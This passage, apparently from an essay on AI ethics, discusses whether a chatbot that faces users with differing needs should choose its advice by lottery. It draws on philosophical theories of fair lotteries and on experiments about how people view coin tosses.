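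They also tested the idea on Swiss unemployment records, where the aim was to help people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Among the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, 63.3 percent did stay unemployed that long, averaged over three kinds of model. Drawing half the places by lottery from people near the cutoff lowered the share among those selected by only 0.8 percentage points. A drop this small suggests that the ranking near the cutoff did little to predict who would stay unemployed.

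A chatbot's answers aren't scarce in the way that jobs are, because giving A to one parent doesn't stop the next from getting it. Probability within a single lottery is limited, however. Two parents who type the same words face the same odds, and raising the probability of A by 10 points lowers the total probability of the other responses by 10 points. This creates a conflict when the parents need different responses, but only because the model doesn't know who is asking. Asking the parent one question could remove the conflict, whereas questioning patients can't fix a shortage of kidneys.

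The conflict is harder to avoid when a reply must be very short, as with a voice assistant that gives one suggestion. It comes from real scarcity when the model's output decides something that people share or compete for, such as the chapel rule or the last appointment at a clinic. Jain and colleagues' argument for lotteries applies most directly to those decisions.

Some who defend lotteries exclude certain decisions from their argument. A court shouldn't randomize verdicts, because each defendant has a claim to a correct verdict, whatever happens to other defendants. A user's claim to competent advice seems similar. Randomizing between two competent answers might be acceptable, but giving some users a worse answer isn't acceptable when a better one was available to all.

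### The same answer from every system

If a developer always gives A, parents in group 2 can ask a different company's model. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, think that such options matter a great deal morally. They argue that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is hiring badly, but she doesn't owe applicants an efficient search for talent. (Racial discrimination does wrong them, for reasons unrelated to arbitrariness.) An arbitrary rule becomes a moral problem when many employers use it, because the people it rejects then lose access to an important part of life.

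Competing companies can all wrongly reject the same person, because systems trained on the same data can make the same mistakes even if different teams build them. Creel and Hellman therefore suggest drawing at random from several good classifiers. In their example, 1,000 people apply for a job and ten are qualified. One classifier finds all ten except Juan, and an equally accurate one finds all except Alice. If every employer uses the first, Juan never gets an interview. Choosing between the two classifiers at random for each decision gives both Juan and Alice a chance without reducing accuracy.

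Suppose a parent in group 2 asks four models about church. If all four always give A, she never sees B. If each flips its own coin, she has a 1 in 16 chance of never seeing B. If two always give A and the other two always give B, she is certain to see both. The argument therefore supports variety across the systems people use, but it doesn't require any one system to be random. It is also weaker for advice than for jobs, because Creel and Hellman's concern depends on how much people lose and how important the loss is. Missing one suggestion about church is a small loss, but getting unsuitable advice on every family matter from every available model would be a larger one.

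### Unequal claims

Broome held that a slightly weaker claim should still get some chance, which suggests a lottery with odds proportional to the strength of the claims. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected with a case in which one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger. If a life matters about a thousand times as much as a finger, the weighted lottery gives the second person a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the medicine, and Hooker saw no reason to take even that risk with the first person's life.

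Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't require the lottery in this case. Refusing a weaker claim any chance is unfair, but so is letting it win, and the second kind of unfairness grows with the gap between the claims. We can write this comparison as a simple formula. Let the claims have strengths a and b, where a is larger and the two add up to 1. Suppose that taking away the weaker claimant's chance costs b in fairness, and that letting the weaker claim win costs k(a − b). A weighted lottery lets it win with probability b, so the lottery is fairer when

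$$b \cdot k(a-b) < b, \quad\text{that is,}\quad a-b < \frac{1}{k}$$

If k is 2, the cutoff is 75 to 25. The lottery is fairer when the claims are closer than that, such as 51 to 49, and giving the good to the stronger claimant is fairer when they are further apart, such as 90 to 10. Piller reaches the same verdicts on the 51–49 and 90–10 cases without a formula, and stresses that the comparison needs an ethical judgment that Broome's theory doesn't supply. Jain and colleagues propose a partial lottery with a similar effect, which settles the clearest cases directly and randomizes among the close ones.

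Weighting by claims can give the opposite odds from maximin. Suppose again that the only responses are A, worth (1, 0), and B, worth (0, 0.5). If the strength of a claim is proportional to the possible gain, the proportional lottery gives A a probability of 2/3, because group 1 stands to gain twice as much as group 2. Maximin, as before, gives A only 1/3. A developer can therefore use Broome's theory to defend maximin's odds only if the two groups stand to gain equally.

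In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that when choosing between saving five people and saving one, tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but one should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness. If 90 percent of parents belong to group 1, always giving A serves 90 percent of them, while a fair coin serves 50 percent. By similar reasoning, the developer might have to admit that always giving A is unfair and do it anyway.

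James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that the right weights are almost impossible to calculate and that a lottery with the wrong weights is unfair. Piller answers that some claims are easy to measure, as when one colleague has worked nine hours on a shared task and another only one. If only a rough range is available, a decision maker could first draw the weight at random from that range. For the loss of an arm against the loss of a finger, he suggests that the stronger claim's share lies between about 75 and 98 percent. But drawing evenly from this range has the same effect as a single lottery that gives the stronger claim an 86.5 percent chance, and the extra step provides no evidence for that figure. Wu (2022), in *Fairness as comparative desert*, finds other problems with Broome's theory but still defends the idea that fairness requires satisfying claims proportionally.

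### Treating like cases alike

Choosing a model's advice by coin flip looks inconsistent, because two parents who send the same message may get opposite advice. Creel and Hellman distinguish two versions of this complaint, one of which is that the decision maker should apply her rule consistently. The coin flip meets this demand, because the rule is a lottery and every user faces the same one.

Someone may instead object that people who are alike in the ways relevant to a rule's purpose should get the same result. If the purpose is to give parents suitable advice, two parents in group 1 are alike, but the coin flip can give them different advice. Always giving A has the opposite fault, since parents in different groups get the same advice when they need different advice. Creel and Hellman think this version of the complaint shows only that a tool does its job less well than it could, which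 doesn't by itself wrong anyone.

Whether randomization is acceptable can depend on what a company has promised. Creel and Hellman accept that people may have a claim to consistent treatment if they relied on a decision maker's announced criteria, and AI companies publish rules for their models. Under the February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, models should apply the same standards and values in similar situations, though their tone and wording may vary. Giving some users short replies and others long ones fits this rule, but telling one parent that church is a household duty and another that it is the teenager's choice fits less well because the answers rest on opposed values.

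Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and asking which way of responding would be best overall. One way is to choose each person's response at random. Whether that is best depends on whether one judges it by people's prospects before the draw or by the answers they get.

### Drawing again

Many chat interfaces let a user request another answer to the same question. If the model chooses between two answers with equal probability, a parent needs two draws on average to get the one she prefers. If her preferred answer has only a 10% chance, she needs ten on average.

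If the answer affects only the parent who asked, it is good that she can ask again. Another draw takes nothing away from anyone, unlike a second coin toss for a kidney, which could take it from another patient. But randomizing is then just a slow way of offering both answers, and it helps only parents who realize there is another answer to look for.

Redrawing is more harmful when people share the result. Suppose a mother and father agree to let the model choose between A and B with equal probability, and the mother does the typing. If she can secretly redraw up to three times, she can get her preferred answer with probability 15/16. The software could prevent this by storing the first result and repeating it, in line with Epstein and Segal's answer to the flip-again problem, but she could still reword the question or open a new account.

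Storing one lottery result is harder to justify if the good arrives in installments. Gerard Vong holds that a fair lottery over such a good must also be spread out over time, but Le Blevennec (2023) disputes this in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*.

### People outside the conversation

The rewards in the church example measure how well an answer suits the parent and leave out the teenager, who has to live with the result. Flipping a coin could therefore be fair between two groups of parents without taking his claims into account. The same is true of the claims of a patient's family, or of tenants and landlords affected by a vote on rent control.

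A defender of randomization could add these people's interests to the rewards, or first remove any response that would wrong them and draw from the rest. The second approach limits what a lottery can justify. If pressuring a fifteen-year-old to attend church would wrong him, response A shouldn't be in the draw, however strong the parents' claims against one another. If it wouldn't wrong him, his interests still count and may make one of the responses better overall.

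### Checking the odds

A user who sees only one answer can't check the odds, because almost any odds could have produced it. Someone who can send the same prompt many times can estimate them. If the true odds are even, 100 independent draws will usually give an estimate within about 10 percentage points, and 1,000 will usually give one within about 3.

This check covers only one wording, one version of the model and the tester's accounts. The odds may differ for a parent who phrases the question another way or whose earlier conversations influence the answer. The developer could also draw the random numbers in advance, publish a cryptographic commitment to them, and reveal them later so that users can confirm that nobody changed them. That would make the draw more like a coin tossed in front of the children in Machina's example, though few users would check.

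There is some evidence that people care how a random choice is made. In *On the Fairness of Random Procedures*, Eliaz and Rubinstein asked 677 current and former game theory students from 58 countries to compare pairs of essentially equivalent procedures. In one pair, an employer has to fire one of the workers who failed an exam. He can go through the results in random order and fire the first worker who failed, or he can identify everyone who failed and draw one of them at random. Each worker who failed has the same chance of being fired either way, but 40 percent of respondents thought the explicit draw was fairer, 6 percent preferred the random order, and 54 percent saw no difference. Ordinary sampling resembles the random-order procedure, because the randomness is hidden in a process that mainly serves another purpose.

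The survey also included a case of random dictatorship. A class can draw one student and let her choose the exam date, or collect everyone's written choice and draw one of the notes. Fifty-two percent thought drawing a note was fairer, while 5 percent thought drawing a student was. Letting people express a view seems to matter even when it doesn't affect their chances. A parent who is asked for her views before the model answers has also taken part, but there is then less need for a lottery.

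### Giving a reason

If a parent asks why the model advised her to keep churchgoing as a household rule, answering that a coin landed that way sounds like a refusal to take her seriously. Creel and Hellman reply to a similar complaint about loans and jobs that a decision maker can have a reason for using a lottery, such as the belief that it is the fairest method. They also like choosing between classifiers at random because each successful applicant still succeeds for a reason, which is that some classifier ranked her among the best.

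The same is partly true of A and B. The model can honestly present a case for each, but the case for A doesn't explain why this parent received A instead of B. To explain that, the model would have to tell her about the draw, and once she knows that B was equally likely, she can ask for it. A developer who is open about the lottery will therefore often end up offering both answers. The lottery works only if users don't know about it or can't act on what they know, as with the chapel rule.

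Explanations also have practical uses. Creel and Hellman note that a rejected borrower can use an explanation to correct mistakes in her records or find out what to change. A parent who learns that the model's advice assumes worship is a family duty can tell the model she disagrees. If the model chose its advice at random, the explanation gives her no such assumption to dispute.

### What people think of coin tosses

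Experiments suggest that many people dislike deciding by coin toss even when they can't see a good reason to favor either side. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) reports ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students. In the first, an older woman and a young man both need the only free intensive-care bed after a car accident. The woman wasn't at fault, but the man, who caused the crash, has longer to live. Some participants judged which argument was stronger, while others had to choose a patient or toss a coin. Later experiments varied the scenario.

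| Decision | Judged the arguments equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care bed | 59% | 17% |
| Intensive-care bed, asked what was fairest | 76% | 36% |
| Kidney transplant | 53% | 26% |
| Order of names on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Going to a play or a concert | 42% | 52% |

People were much more willing to flip a coin to choose an evening out than to decide a matter of life and death. This matches the test questions above, where randomizing was easiest to accept for matters of style. It is also a problem for the argument from claims, which implies that lotteries should matter most when claims are strong, because most people reject lotteries in those cases.

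The wording of the third option in the intensive-care story had a large effect. It was chosen by 30 percent of people when it was to toss a coin, 67 percent when it was to "use a random device", and 78 percent when it was to give both patients an equal chance. People seem to like the principle of equal chances more than the act of randomizing. A company that surveys its users about "equal chances" could therefore misjudge how they would react to actually getting a random answer.

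Removing every difference between the patients did little to make a coin flip more acceptable. Participants who read about two middle-aged women rated it 3.0 out of 10, compared with 3.3 for the original pair. They rated it higher for the two women, at 5.5, only when they had already read the other story. Suspected bias made a clearer difference. In the kidney story, the coin flip's rating rose from 3.7 to 5.5 when the doctor was a distant relative of one of the patients. This suggests that a developer could more easily defend a lottery to users who suspect the company of favoring one side, if those users trust the odds.

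Evidence from laboratory games played for money is more favorable to randomization. Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), in *Fair Procedures*, studied games in which one player proposes and the other accepts or rejects. They found that an unbiased lottery was an acceptable substitute for an unbiased division, and that players accepted and rejected the two in similar patterns. Players were also more willing to accept an unequal result from an unbiased draw than from a biased one. But these players had to agree on how to share money, whereas a good answer for one chatbot user usually takes nothing away from another.

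In *‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk*, Krawczyk and Le Lec let people share their chances of winning a prize with a passive player. The two players' draws were independent in one version, and in another, one player won exactly when the other lost. A substantial share of people gave away some of their chances even in the second version. A wish for equal results can't explain this, because exactly one player would win regardless. But they gave away less than when the draws were independent, so concern for equal chances can't be the whole explanation either. In similar games where players can give up money to improve someone else's chance of a prize, people share chances, but less than they share guaranteed money.

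People can also object to a random choice between two options that they would accept separately. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer et al., 2019) reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants, in areas such as health care and self-driving car design. Participants often considered it appropriate to give everyone A or to give everyone B, but inappropriate to assign people to A or B at random to find out which worked better, even when they had no reason to think that either was better. Part of the objection may be to experimenting on people, which a lottery for fairness doesn't involve. Still, a developer can't assume that users who would accept either A or B for everyone will accept a model that chooses between them at random.
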